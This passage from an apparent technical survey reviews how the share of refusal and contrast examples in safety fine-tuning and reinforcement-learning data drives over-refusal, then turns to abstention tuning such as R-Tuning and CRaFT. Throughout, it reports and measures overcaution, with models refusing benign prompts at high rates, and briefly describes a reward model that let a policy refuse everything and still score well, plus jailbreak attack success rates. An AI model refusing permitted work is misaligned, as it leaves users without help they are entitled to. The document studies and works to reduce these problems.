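| 90/10 | 24.3/94.8 | 11.3/84.1 | – | – | – |
| 95/5 | 17.7/92.4 | 8.6/79.0 | 26.1/93.5 | 22.6/92.0 | 18.8/92.0 |

These ratios give the share of the data from each context stratum. Within the strata, every mixture was meant to teach the model to answer benign prompts and refuse harmful ones. A model that learned this perfectly would score 0/100 in every row, and none of the models came close.

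Cutting the refusals generally lowered both rates, with a few small reversals. $B$ changed much less than the data did. Between 70/30 and 95/5, the refusal share fell by five-sixths, while the benign refusal rate fell by only about a quarter for Llama and a little over a third for ALLaM and the two Qwen models.

The starting model made a large difference too. The 95/5 mixture raised Llama's benign refusal rate from 10.6% to 26.1% but lowered Fanar's from 28.8% to 8.6%. Every mixture lowered Fanar's rate, so adding refusals to the data doesn't always increase over-refusal. The benign examples may have corrected Fanar's existing tendency to refuse.

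Zbib and colleagues warn that these sweeps do not estimate the causal effect of the ratio. They did not fully equalise the amount of training across mixtures, and their records lack the number of examples used at each ratio, so the 95/5 and 70/30 runs could differ in more than their ratio. Zbib and colleagues also tested six mixtures on ALLaM, five on Fanar and only three on each of the other models.

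Their repeat runs give further reason for caution. They retrained each model at 80/20, 90/10 and 95/5 with the examples in four different file orders. The training software reshuffled the examples by default, so the file order did not determine the order in which the model saw them. Still, ALLaM's $B$ at 80/20 varied from 12.2% to 23.2% across the four runs, and it was 25.8% in the main sweep. That spread is wider than the drop from 28.1% to 17.7% between 70/30 and 95/5. The run at 12.2% refused fewer benign prompts than any of ALLaM's 95/5 runs, although its data had four times the share of refusals.

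This seems more likely to come from some other difference between the ALLaM runs than from random variation. When the researchers repeated one chosen configuration per model with three random seeds, the standard deviation of $B$ was at most 0.57 points. The other four models varied less than ALLaM, with Llama's $B$ at 80/20 staying between 31.8% and 36.7%.

The rates also depended on the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training). On the 70/30 mixture, ALLaM was at 39.9/98.2 after 50 steps and 19.5/92.4 after 200, the latter close to its final result on 95/5 data. Llama's $B$ rose from 35.1% to 42.4% and then fell to 37.1%, while Fanar's rose from 13.2% to 19.5% and then fell to 13.1%. Stopping at a different step could change the benign refusal rate as much as a large change in the mixture could.

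### A grid of safety and contrast examples

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) separately varied the number of safety examples and the number of contrast examples. Safety examples pair harmful prompts with safe responses. Contrast examples pair harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones with helpful answers, which may include a warning or leave out a risky detail. The researchers started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had taught to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests.

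They began with safety examples alone. Raising the number from 600 to 1,800 cut the share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts from 2.75% to 0.70%. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%, with no clear trend. They judged 1,200 safety examples to be the most balanced amount, then added between 600 and 1,400 contrast examples to sets of 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 safety examples. Each cell below shows the unsafe rate and then the over-refusal rate, in percent, and lower is better for both.

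| Safety examples | No contrast examples | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00/13.0 | 1.90/3.2 | 1.95/2.0 | 1.55/2.2 | 1.60/1.2 | 1.50/1.0 |
| 1,200 | 0.85/12.0 | 1.45/4.0 | 1.45/2.8 | 1.10/2.8 | 1.10/1.4 | 1.20/1.8 |
| 1,400 | 0.80/12.2 | 1.15/5.0 | 1.10/2.4 | 1.10/4.2 | 1.10/2.0 | 1.05/1.6 |

Most of the drop in over-refusal came from the first 600 contrast examples. With 1,000 safety examples, they cut over-refusal from 13.0% to 3.2%, and another 800 brought it to 1.0%. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.00% to 1.90%, then fell to 1.50%.

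Li and colleagues chose 1,200 safety and 1,200 contrast examples because the model had converged and was balanced on both measures, and because the dataset was small and evenly split. Among the other mixtures with contrast examples, there are only two that no mixture in this group beats on both rates at once: 1,000 safety with 1,400 contrast examples, and 1,400 of each. The differences between these three mixtures are tiny, since the over-refusal test had 500 prompts, so 1.4% is seven refusals and 1.8% is nine. The grid is decent evidence for including plenty of contrast examples, but it can't show that an even split is better than similar ratios.

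The low over-refusal rates also depended on the test. The validation prompts came from the same source and rewriting process as the contrast examples in training. On five public benchmarks, the final dataset of 1,200 and 1,200 gave an average over-refusal rate of 27.7%, compared with 1.4% in the grid. The final training settings, which included a higher learning rate, could explain part of that gap.

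A comparison on the public benchmarks, with the total fixed at 2,400 examples, shows the effect of the ratio more clearly:

| Training data | Average unsafe rate | Average over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half safety, half contrast | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Contrast examples only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing half of the safety examples removed about 29 points of over-refusal and added about 2 points of unsafe responses. Replacing the other half removed only 10 more points of over-refusal and added 23 points of unsafe responses. Linear interpolation between no replacement and full replacement would have predicted the halfway results badly.

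Training only on safety examples did not produce the near-total refusal that Zbib and colleagues saw, even though several of these benchmarks consist of prompts chosen to provoke refusals. The two papers used different models, responses and training settings, so the reason is unclear.

The amount of data can also matter when its composition stays about the same. Li and colleagues trained the same Llama model once on WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 examples that contains both kinds, and once on a random sample of 2,400 of them. The full dataset gave lower average rates of both unsafe responses (10.8% against 17.7%) and over-refusal (28.5% against 36.8%). When they trained Qwen3.5-9B instead, the full dataset also gave less over-refusal, but the unsafe rate barely changed.

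### Earlier experiments with the share of safety data

Developers knew about this trade-off before the 2026 studies. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) showed that adding some safety examples to ordinary instruction data reduced harmful responses with little loss of general quality, but adding too many made the models refuse safe questions in XSTest. Lu and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that training data with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. According to Li and colleagues, over-refusal grew beyond 2,000 safety examples.

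Later tests of the same recipe were less reassuring. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) added different numbers of safe examples to an instruction dataset and then attacked the trained models. Attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time with 100 safe examples, 73.3% with 300, 63.0% with 500 and 60.0% with 1,000, so a tenfold increase in examples lowered the success rate by only 9.6 points. A small share of refusals may be enough to teach a model to refuse plain harmful requests but not to resist deliberate attacks.

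In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta varied the share of safety data. As the share rose, the models handled risky prompts much better and their average helpfulness score stayed about the same. False refusals increased on both ordinary helpfulness prompts and a set of borderline prompts. They were rare on the ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all of the safety data, but much more common on the borderline ones. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would therefore have missed nearly all of the increase. This pattern fits Lu and colleagues' account of similarity, since borderline prompts are closer to the ones in the safety data.

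### Prompt ratios in reinforcement learning

The ratio works differently in reinforcement learning, because the data supplies only prompts and the model writes the responses. Consider a group of prompts that the model cannot tell apart, a share $q$ of which are harmful. Suppose that refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one earns a reward of 1, and that mistakes earn nothing. A model that refuses with probability $p$ has an average reward of

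$$R(p)=qp+(1-q)(1-p).$$

This is linear in $p$, so the best policy is to always refuse when $q$ is above one half and never refuse when it is below. Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts with correct responses would instead settle at $p=q$. Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from where it started, which makes the switch between never and always refusing more gradual. Unequal rewards would move the threshold away from one half.

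Mu and colleagues varied the prompt mix in this kind of training at OpenAI. Their rewards came partly from a language model that checked each response against written rules. The default mix had about as many prompts calling for a hard refusal as prompts calling for an answer. Changing that ratio produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. They separately varied how many of their safety-related prompts they used in training. Using more made the model safer and improved the style of its refusals, but slightly increased over-refusal.

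They also increased the number of prompts calling for a soft refusal from about a quarter of the number calling for an answer to roughly the same number. The model then wrote better soft refusals, and its other safety results did not get worse. This is a rare case of a ratio change improving one behaviour without visibly worsening others, possibly because self-harm requests are fairly easy to tell apart from the rest.

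Other results in the paper show how much the reward matters when the prompts stay fixed. The appendix lists these scores, but the over-refusal and safety values appear to be swapped in most rows. For example, it gives the model trained on human safety labels 99.3% for avoiding over-refusal and 75.3% for avoiding unsafe content, but the main text describes that model as very safe and prone to over-refusal. The rows for models trained on outdated safety data match the text as printed.

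With the headings exchanged, the human-label model refused 24.7% of the prompts it should have answered. Adding the rule-based reward cut this to 8.3%, consistent with the 16-point improvement in the main text. Both models trained on the same prompts.

### Why a ratio does not transfer

In most of these experiments, a larger share of refusals or safety examples made models refuse more, both when they should and when they shouldn't. *DataRx* (2026) found exceptions when fine-tuning three models on a mix of safety examples and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A larger share of safety examples from the BeaverTails dataset made the models less safe. A few examples from another dataset, Aegis, helped a lot, but adding more sometimes let more attacks through. *DataRx* suggests that the BeaverTails examples were noisy and that the limited range of the Aegis examples led the models to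 overfit to particular risks. More safety data therefore increases refusals fairly reliably only if the examples are good and varied.

The wording of the refusals can change the result even when their number stays fixed. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) replaced a growing share of its safety examples with versions in which the response first reflects on whether the request is safe. As this share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points, Llama-2-7B's false refusals fell consistently while its safety stayed about the same. In *Refuse without Refusal*, training on responses that gave only a reason for declining led to fewer false refusals than training on responses with an explicit refusal statement, at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 safety examples.

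Larger models seem to need a smaller share of safety data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter (8B) models needed proportionally more of it than the 70B models to reach similar safety. The larger models were better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones, so they had a better balance between unsafe responses and false refusals. Results from other papers are consistent with this. With Lu and colleagues' mixture, Qwen2.5-7B resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, while Qwen2.5-1.5B resisted only a little over 75%. At 95/5 in the Arabic sweep, the 3B and 7B Qwen models refused the same share of harmful prompts, but the 3B model refused nearly four percentage points more of the benign ones.

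Size is a poor predictor across model families, though. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on their dataset of 1,200 and 1,200, with the same ratio and settings as the Llama model, and it was less cautious. It over-refused less on average, 15.9% against 27.7%, but gave more unsafe responses, 9.7% against 4.4%.

Fanar, the largest of the five models in the Arabic study, needed the most refusals in its data. For each model, Zbib and colleagues looked for the run with the lowest benign refusal rate among those that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. That run used the 95/5 mixture for four models and 80/20 for Fanar. At 95/5, Fanar failed to refuse about one harmful prompt in five, and even at 80/20, one of three repeats fell just short of 90%.

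## Why must ratios be set separately for each kind of prompt?

Two hypothetical datasets each contain 200 harmful prompts and 800 benign ones. The selective dataset pairs every harmful prompt with a refusal and every benign prompt with an answer. The indiscriminate dataset pairs 20% of each kind with refusals (40 harmful and 160 benign) and the rest with answers. Both datasets have 200 refusals in 1,000 examples, an overall refusal rate of 20%. A model that reproduced its data exactly would have an operating point ($B/H$) of 0/100 after training on the selective dataset and 20/20 after training on the indiscriminate one.

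If a developer deletes half of the refusals at random, the overall rate falls to 11.1% in both datasets. The indiscriminate dataset then has refusals for 11.1% of both its harmful and its benign prompts. In the selective dataset, every remaining harmful prompt still has a refusal, but only 100 of these prompts are left. The developer has deleted half of the correct refusals from a dataset that had no refusals of benign prompts.

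### Deleting refusals at random

Most real datasets fall between these extremes. Suppose 180 of the 200 harmful prompts and 240 of the 800 benign ones have refusals. The developer wants refusals for only 5% of the benign prompts and deletes refusals at random until the data reach that figure.

| Share of refusals kept | Benign prompts with refusals | Harmful prompts with refusals | Overall refusal rate |
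|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.0% | 90.0% | 42.0% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 81.8% | 26.6% |
| 25% | 9.7% | 69.2% | 15.3% |
| 12.3% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 8.2% |

When the benign prompts reach 5%, nearly half of the remaining harmful prompts have answers. A model that matched these data would have a low $B$ and a dangerously low $H$.

The two rates fall together because random deletion multiplies the odds of a refusal by the same factor in every stratum. If a share $f$ of the refusals remains, then

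$$\text{new odds}=f\times\text{old odds}.$$

The odds of a refusal start at 9 to 1 for harmful prompts and 3 to 7 for benign ones, so they are 21 times as high for harmful prompts. This ratio is the same in every row of the table. Giving all refusals a lower weight, or all answers a higher one, also leaves it unchanged.

Treating the two kinds of prompt separately avoids the problem. The developer can delete 211 of the 240 benign refusals and leave the harmful prompts alone, which gives refusal rates of 5% on benign prompts and 90% on harmful ones. Rewriting the 20 answers to harmful prompts as refusals would then raise the harmful-prompt rate to 100%.

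### OpenAI's missing comparisons

Mu and colleagues found a similar fault in preference data, where it was harder to see. Annotators at OpenAI collected four responses to each safety-related prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. For a request that called for a hard refusal, a perfect refusal got a 7 and a response with disallowed content got a 1.

The annotators' instructions called for a varied set of responses but did not specify how many of the prompts that should be answered needed a refusal among their four responses. Only a third of these prompts had a low-ranked refusal. By the human labels, the training set contained 2,679 prompts that should be answered and the same number that called for a hard refusal. If each hard-refusal prompt supplied one high-ranked refusal, there would be about 2,679 high-ranked refusals and 893 low-ranked ones, which matches the three-to-one imbalance that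 Mu and colleagues report.

For two-thirds of the safe prompts, the reward model's training data had no comparison that ranked a refusal below an answer. On safe prompts, it scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. A chat model trained on those scores could refuse everything and earn high rewards on harmful prompts while losing very little on safe ones. The first model got a perfect safety score but refused every prompt in the evaluation that it should have answered.

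The safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. The rest consisted of helpfulness comparisons with no unsafe requests and probably few refusals, so the reward model may have learned about refusals mostly from the small safety set. A developer who calculated the share of refusals across the whole dataset would have found it tiny and had little reason to worry.

The researchers repaired the data by replacing one non-ideal response to each safe prompt with a refusal from a hand-written list of about 50. Every safe prompt then had at least one comparison in which a refusal lost. They did not need to delete any good refusals or change the balance between safe and harmful prompts.

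The second model no longer refused everything, but the repair left a lot of over-refusal. In a human evaluation of OpenAI's large model, the version trained on the repaired data refused 15.3% of the prompts it should have answered and gave no unsafe responses. A version trained without the safety data refused 1.9% of those prompts but gave unsafe responses 6.4% of the time.

Mu and colleagues found the fault only after a full run of reinforcement learning. A developer could catch it earlier by comparing the reward model's average scores for refusals and answers on safe prompts, which takes far less work than training a chat model.

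### Refusals spread to other kinds of prompt

Setting the right ratio for one kind of prompt is not enough if the data lacks the other kinds. Jain and colleagues tested this with questions about time. They trained Llama-3 8B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with almost no refusals, and added up to 2,000 examples in which the model declined to answer a question. These questions either concerned events after the model's training data ended or were ambiguous about the date. Many of the responses were strictly abstentions rather than refusals.

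The model also began to decline other questions. Its refusal rate rose from about 0% to about 15% on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, and from about 40% to about 50% on the other kinds of request in CoCoNot. The increase on TriviaQA is plainly an error, but the increase on CoCoNot may be welcome, since those requests call for some form of refusal. Both rates had already begun to rise with 200 refusals in the data.

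The researchers then added one contrast example for each refusal. Each contrast example paired a question about a dated event within the model's training period with an answer. Refusal rates on TriviaQA and the other CoCoNot categories no longer rose. Every run in this comparison also used the researchers' special refusal token, so a one-to-one ratio might not work as well without it.

A second experiment included models without the token and used far fewer contrast examples. Jain and colleagues added about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot to UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary conversations. The trained model wrongly refused 31.8% of 379 test questions that resembled the prompts refused in CoCoNot but should have been answered. Adding about 1,000 contrast examples, or one for every ten refusals, cut this to 18.2%. Training on UltraChat alone had produced a rate of 1.3%, so the contrast examples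 reversed less than half of the increase.

Among the requests that the model should decline, refusal rates fell for some categories but not others. The model kept refusing 99.2% of unsafe requests, and its refusal rate rose slightly on two other categories. The rate fell from 92.4% to 86.6% on incomplete requests and from 86.6% to 84.0% on requests that treat the model as human. An average over all the refusal categories would have hidden most of these changes.

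Refusals trained on one kind of harm can spread to other requests much more widely than the trivia result suggests. In one of its baseline tests, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) trained six models on refusals from one category of harm at a time, with about 700 examples per category and no benign data. Across the 30 combinations of model and category, the models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but they also refused 18.6% to 99.2% of benign ones.

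### Which benign prompts to include

Evidence suggests that adding benign prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones is a better way to stop this spread than adding just any large set of benign examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, made such prompts by removing the harmful part of each request in the safety data. For example, they turned a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents into one about opening a filing cabinet legally and retrieving documents.

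Before safety training, a version of Llama-3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up prompts. After safety training with a loss that weighted harmful examples at 0.2 and benign examples at 0.8, it refused 71.4%. The rate fell to 45.4% when the researchers rewrote the prompts in more general terms, such as asking how to obtain documents safely from an office. This supports Lu and colleagues' explanation that refusals spread from one prompt to similar ones.

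Xue and colleagues then compared two sources of benign training data, about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca and 248 cleaned-up prompts with answers. Averaged over five benign benchmarks, the Llama model refused 89.6% of prompts when trained with the Alpaca examples and 28.5% when trained with the cleaned-up ones. A Qwen model refused 67.5% and 28.5%, respectively. The cleaned-up examples made the Llama model slightly less safe, as the share of harmful prompts it did not refuse, across three sets, rose from about 0.5% to 4.4%.

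These numbers need some caution because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, and because the Llama model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of school mathematics problems, an unusually severe collapse. Still, 248 examples were more effective than about 22,000 for both models. Choosing a dataset by its number of benign examples, without checking how closely they resemble the refusals, would have meant choosing the wrong one.

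Even closely matched examples do not always bring over-refusal back to its starting level. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,194 jailbreaks paired with safe responses. Jailbreaks disguise harmful requests through role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar tricks. In some runs, the training data also included one benign prompt with a similar disguise for each jailbreak.

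| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attacks that succeed | Refusal of benign prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusal of plain benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Jailbreaks only | 2–3% | 74–84% | 32–36% |
| Jailbreaks and benign look-alikes, 1:1 | 5–8% | 30–51% | 14–17% |

The ranges cover different test sets and ways of choosing the jailbreaks. Training on the same number of plain benign prompts, without any jailbreaks, raised refusal of the look-alikes by only 8 to 10 points, so fine-tuning by itself does not explain the jump.

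A one-to-one ratio prevented the spread in the experiment with dated questions but only reduced it here. One likely reason is that a date clearly separates the questions to answer from those to decline. The difference between a harmful and a harmless role-play can be buried in a long prompt, which makes it harder to learn.

The choice of jailbreaks also mattered, even between runs with the same number of examples and the same one-to-one ratio. With look-alikes included, runs that used the jailbreaks most likely to fool the original model ended with fewer successful attacks than runs that used a random selection (5.1% against 7.9%), but they refused more of the benign look-alikes (49–51% against 30–40%).

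### A refusal boundary inside one topic

López-Ávila and colleagues applied the same idea to a policy that divides a single topic. Their model was meant to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda or targeted persuasion, but answer other political questions. A single ratio for politics would be useless, because both kinds of prompt mention the same parties, events and institutions.

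One pair of prompts in López-Ávila and colleagues' test set concerns the Australian Border Force and the country's refugee policy in 2020. The benign prompt asks what role the force played in carrying out the policy, while the harmful one asks the model to argue that the force's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. The developer decides whether such a request counts as benign or harmful, and the researchers acknowledge that this is a value judgment rather than a fact about the prompt.

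To make training pairs, they gave a generator an existing harmful prompt and had it write two new prompts on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. They asked for clear cases 40% of the time, borderline cases 40% of the time and a mixture for the rest. The full study combined several components in different ways:

| Component | Examples | What it should teach |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of political manipulation | 32,405 to 40,401, depending on the version | Refuse the target requests |
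| Harmful prompts from the pairs | 36,883 | Refuse near the boundary |
| Benign prompts from the pairs | About 5,000 | Answer near the boundary |
| General benign prompts | About 5,000 | Keep answering ordinary requests |
| Benign prompts that sound dangerous | 11,955 | Ignore alarming words in harmless contexts |

The versions of the refusal set differ mainly in what the researchers did when the first attempt at a prompt produced no usable refusal. For the general benign prompts, the researchers also compared responses from different sources.

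Harmful and benign examples used different losses. For harmful prompts, the researchers used the standard loss. For benign prompts, they penalised the model for moving away from its own behaviour before safety training. At each token position, this penalty is

$$D=\sum_v p_0(v)\ln\frac{p_0(v)}{p(v)},$$

where $p_0(v)$ is the original model's probability for a possible next token $v$, and $p(v)$ is the current model's probability for it. The penalty is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. It grows if the original model would probably begin an answer but the current model would probably begin a refusal.

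Training on answers to benign prompts with the standard loss pushes the refusal probability towards zero, but this penalty pulls it back to its original level for each prompt. That is sensible for Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, because it originally refused only 2% of the safe prompts in XSTest. It would be a poor choice for a model that already refused too much, because the penalty would preserve the excessive refusals.

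The balance between the losses also depends on response length. The training code weighted each loss by its number of tokens, so a small set of benign examples with long responses could carry more weight than its share of the examples.

The researchers tested the resulting model on 1,539 new pairs of benign and harmful prompts. Adding 4,986 benign prompts from the training pairs, about an eighth of the mixture, cut wrongful refusals from 32.9% to 4.2% of the benign test prompts, but also cut correct refusals from 91.9% to 87.7% of the harmful ones. The model answered about 443 more benign prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones.

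A similar comparison on two models, with a checked version of the benign pairs and longer training, gave results in the same direction. Wrongful refusals fell from 53.0% to 4.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 82.0% to 28.7% for a DeepSeek model, while correct refusals fell by 2.9 and 4.4 points. The same change had almost no effect on XSTest, where Qwen stayed at 13.2% and the DeepSeek model moved from 18.0% to 19.2%. The political pairs reduced errors near the political boundary but did not reduce refusals of harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words. López-Ávila and colleagues used a separate component for those prompts, and it reduced refusals on XSTest.

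The main effect is much larger than the differences between random seeds, which reached 6.5 points for wrongful refusals on the pairs. The test was fairly easy, though. The test pairs came from an earlier set of source prompts, but the same kind of generator wrote them. The researchers also tested only one topic and had not fully checked for near-duplicates between training and test data. The result shows that paired data can separate two policies within a topic, but real users may express the distinction in ways that the generated prompts do not cover.

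### How fine should the strata be?

Even a very small stratum can affect the model. *Refuse without Refusal* used 256 harmful prompts paired with responses that explained why the request was a problem. It added an explicit refusal statement to only about 51 of the responses, those whose prompts contained a particular word, such as "kill" or "drug". The trained model then complied less often with harmless prompts containing that word, while its behaviour on other harmless prompts stayed largely the same.

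About 51 examples were therefore enough to teach the model a separate policy for one word. In an ordinary dataset this could happen by accident, and a developer who checked only the broad categories "harmful" and "benign" would not notice. Splitting the data further makes such differences visible. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, divides both harmful and benign prompts into plain and adversarial versions. The extra split is useful because plain benign prompts and benign look-alikes can have very different refusal rates, as they did in Gupta and colleagues' table of results.

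But the number of strata grows quickly. Splitting 10,000 examples by harmfulness, ten topics, five languages and three prompt lengths creates 300 strata, averaging 33 examples each. A 5% target in a stratum of that size would mean fewer than two examples. Even the set of dangerous-sounding prompts that López-Ávila and colleagues designed has this problem. Seven of its 18 prompt types supply 11,019 of the 11,955 examples. The other 11 share 936, and the smallest has only 60.

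Small strata also make the trained model harder to check. If a model refuses 5 of 50 test prompts, its measured refusal rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 860 prompts per stratum, so a developer with 300 strata would need over 250,000 test prompts.

Label errors also limit how accurately a developer can set the ratio for each kind of prompt. Suppose the developer has the 200 harmful and 800 benign prompts from the start of this section but doesn't know which are which. A classifier labels them and gets 10% of each kind wrong. If the developer pairs every prompt labelled harmful with a refusal and every other prompt with an answer, the dataset will match the labels exactly but contain refusals for 80 benign prompts and answers for 20 harmful ones. Because benign prompts are more common, 31% of the refusals will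 be wrong even though the classifier was 90% accurate.

Errors of this size are realistic. Mu and colleagues compared human and automatic labels for the type of response each prompt needed. Humans agreed with 85% of the automatic labels for answering, 90% of those for hard refusal and 96% of those for soft refusal. If the 85% rate held for the 2,855 training prompts automatically labelled as ones to answer, people would have assigned about 430 of them to another type. Splitting the prompts into more types creates more places where human and automatic labels can differ.

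Some fine-grained categories also overlap. Jain and colleagues tried to control five types of refusal separately and mostly succeeded, but their method did not work the same way on requests that treat the model as human. Many of these requests asked for stock or financial recommendations. The model could decline such a request because it lacks current prices, because it can't see the user's portfolio or because financial advice may be unsafe. If the categories have different target ratios, the request's target depends on its label, and two careful annotators could reasonably label it differently.

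A sensible compromise is to set ratios for broad strata and measure rates within finer ones to find where a broad target is failing. Mu and colleagues divided their prompts into nine content categories but set training proportions for only three response types. If benign medical questions meet their target overall but the model still refuses far too many of those about drug doses, the developer has good reason to make dose questions a separate stratum, provided there are enough of them for training and testing.

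## How are hedging and "I don't know" answers rebalanced?

A model that isn't sure when a bridge opened can abstain by declining to give a year, or hedge by answering "probably 1932". Developers change how often a model does either mostly through regeneration, which here means replacing an answer in the fine-tuning data with an admission of ignorance or adding an expression of doubt to it. Nearly all the published experiments concern abstention, though researchers usually call it "refusal" and an excess of it "over-refusal".

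Whether a trivia question calls for "I don't know" depends on the model, while a request for help with a burglary is harmful whichever model receives it. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 54.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 66.8%. At least 12.8% of the questions therefore belong in different strata for the two models. A dataset built around Llama-2 would train Llama-3 to say "I don't know" to some questions it can answer correctly, so the developer has to measure the strata again for each model.

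### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced the procedure that much of the later work builds on:

1. Ask the model each question in the training set once.
2. Compare its answers with the recorded ones, and split the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. Rewrite the training responses so that the questions it got wrong have an admission of uncertainty.
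4. Fine-tune the model on both groups with the standard loss.

The main version keeps the correct answer for every question, then adds "I am sure" if the model answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it didn't. The "I am unsure" responses are hedges because they still include an answer. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of ignorance, which makes the response an abstention. Two later methods, CRaFT and GRAIT, do the same.

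Nobody chooses the ratio in this procedure. A model that gets 40% of the questions wrong will train on 40% unsure responses, and a weaker model will train on more. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that does fix the ratio. It asks each question ten times and calculates the entropy of the answers,

$$u=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer $j$. Ten identical answers give $u=0$, and an even split between two answers gives about 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure", however much the model knows.

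Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured average precision, which is 100 if every correct answer has a higher confidence score than every wrong one. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU, R-Tuning raised average precision from 51.9 to 68.9 in subjects that appeared in training and from 67.4 to 77.4 in other subjects. Most other gains were smaller, and ordinary fine-tuning did better in two of the 12 comparisons. Average precision depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't show whether a model expresses doubt too often.

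### The default on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why rewriting these answers works. A model has little knowledge to connect an unfamiliar question with its recorded answer. It can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions look like as a group. The best guess that ignores the content of the question is

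$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{i\in\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training target for example $i$. In supervised fine-tuning, this guess is simply the distribution of responses among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues proposed that models fall back on it when they meet unfamiliar questions after training.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU. In one dataset, the correct letters were evenly spread over A, B, C and D. In another, the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions moved towards the distribution of letters in its own unfamiliar training examples.

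A test on TriviaQA compared models trained on two datasets with the same number of "I don't know" responses. One dataset attached these responses to unfamiliar questions, while the other spread them across familiar and unfamiliar ones. The model trained on the first dataset abstained more as questions became less familiar, but the other model's behaviour didn't vary with familiarity.

In reinforcement learning, the reward for abstaining takes over the job of the ratio. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If a model has probability $c$ of being right, answering earns $2c-3(1-c)=5c-3$ on average. With a reward of $a$ for abstaining, it should abstain whenever

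$$c<\frac{3+a}{5}.$$

When the reward for abstaining is $a=0$, the model should abstain on any question it has less than a 60% chance of getting right, and when $a=-3$, it should never abstain. On unfamiliar questions, the trained models increasingly abstained when the reward was 0 and guessed when it was −3.

### Why correctness labels lead to over-abstention

Replacing a model's wrong answers with "I don't know" in its fine-tuning data can make it answer many fewer questions correctly. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. They propose two causes.

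Zhu and colleagues call one cause static conflict, where very similar questions have opposite labels. Asking each question only once makes this likely. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each of two questions right, R-Tuning will give them opposite labels 48% of the time. To measure the conflict, they matched each abstention example with the answered question most similar to it in the model's internal representation, then counted how often the similarity passed a high threshold, such as 0.97. As Lu and colleagues found for harmful-sounding prompts, training a model to give a response to one prompt also makes that response more likely on similar prompts.

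The cutoff for "known" can add to the problem. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) uses a default confidence threshold of 1.0. If a developer sampled ten answers and required all of them to be right, a question the model gets right 90% of the time would have only a 35% chance of counting as known.

The other cause is dynamic conflict, where the model becomes able to answer a question during training but the target answer in the data is still "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions it already answered well. Its correctness then rose on 69% of the 5,175 MMLU questions where it had been below 0.5, but on only 12% of the 42,457 such questions in TriviaQA.

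The improvements counted in these percentages could be tiny. On MMLU, correctness was measured as the probability the model gave to the right letter, which nearly any training will change slightly. On TriviaQA, it was the share of ten sampled answers that were right, which often stays at exactly zero. The 69% therefore probably overstates how many questions moved from unknown to known.

### How CRaFT selects its examples

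CRaFT, the method that Zhu and colleagues designed to reduce both conflicts, uses three measurements of each question:

- Correctness, $\mu$, is the probability of the right letter or the share of ten sampled answers that are right.
- Certainty, $\sigma$, is high when the model puts most of its probability on one letter, or when its ten answers have similar meanings. A model can be certain and wrong.
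- The change in correctness, $\Delta\mu$, is correctness after a short rehearsal minus correctness before it. The rehearsal fine-tunes a copy of the model on questions that it already answers correctly.

Questions with high correctness are candidates to keep their answers. Questions with low correctness are candidates for "I don't know" only if $\Delta\mu$ is negative, so CRaFT discards those on which the model is improving. The developer sets how many examples to take from each group, and CRaFT selects the high-correctness questions with the highest certainty and the low-correctness questions with the lowest.

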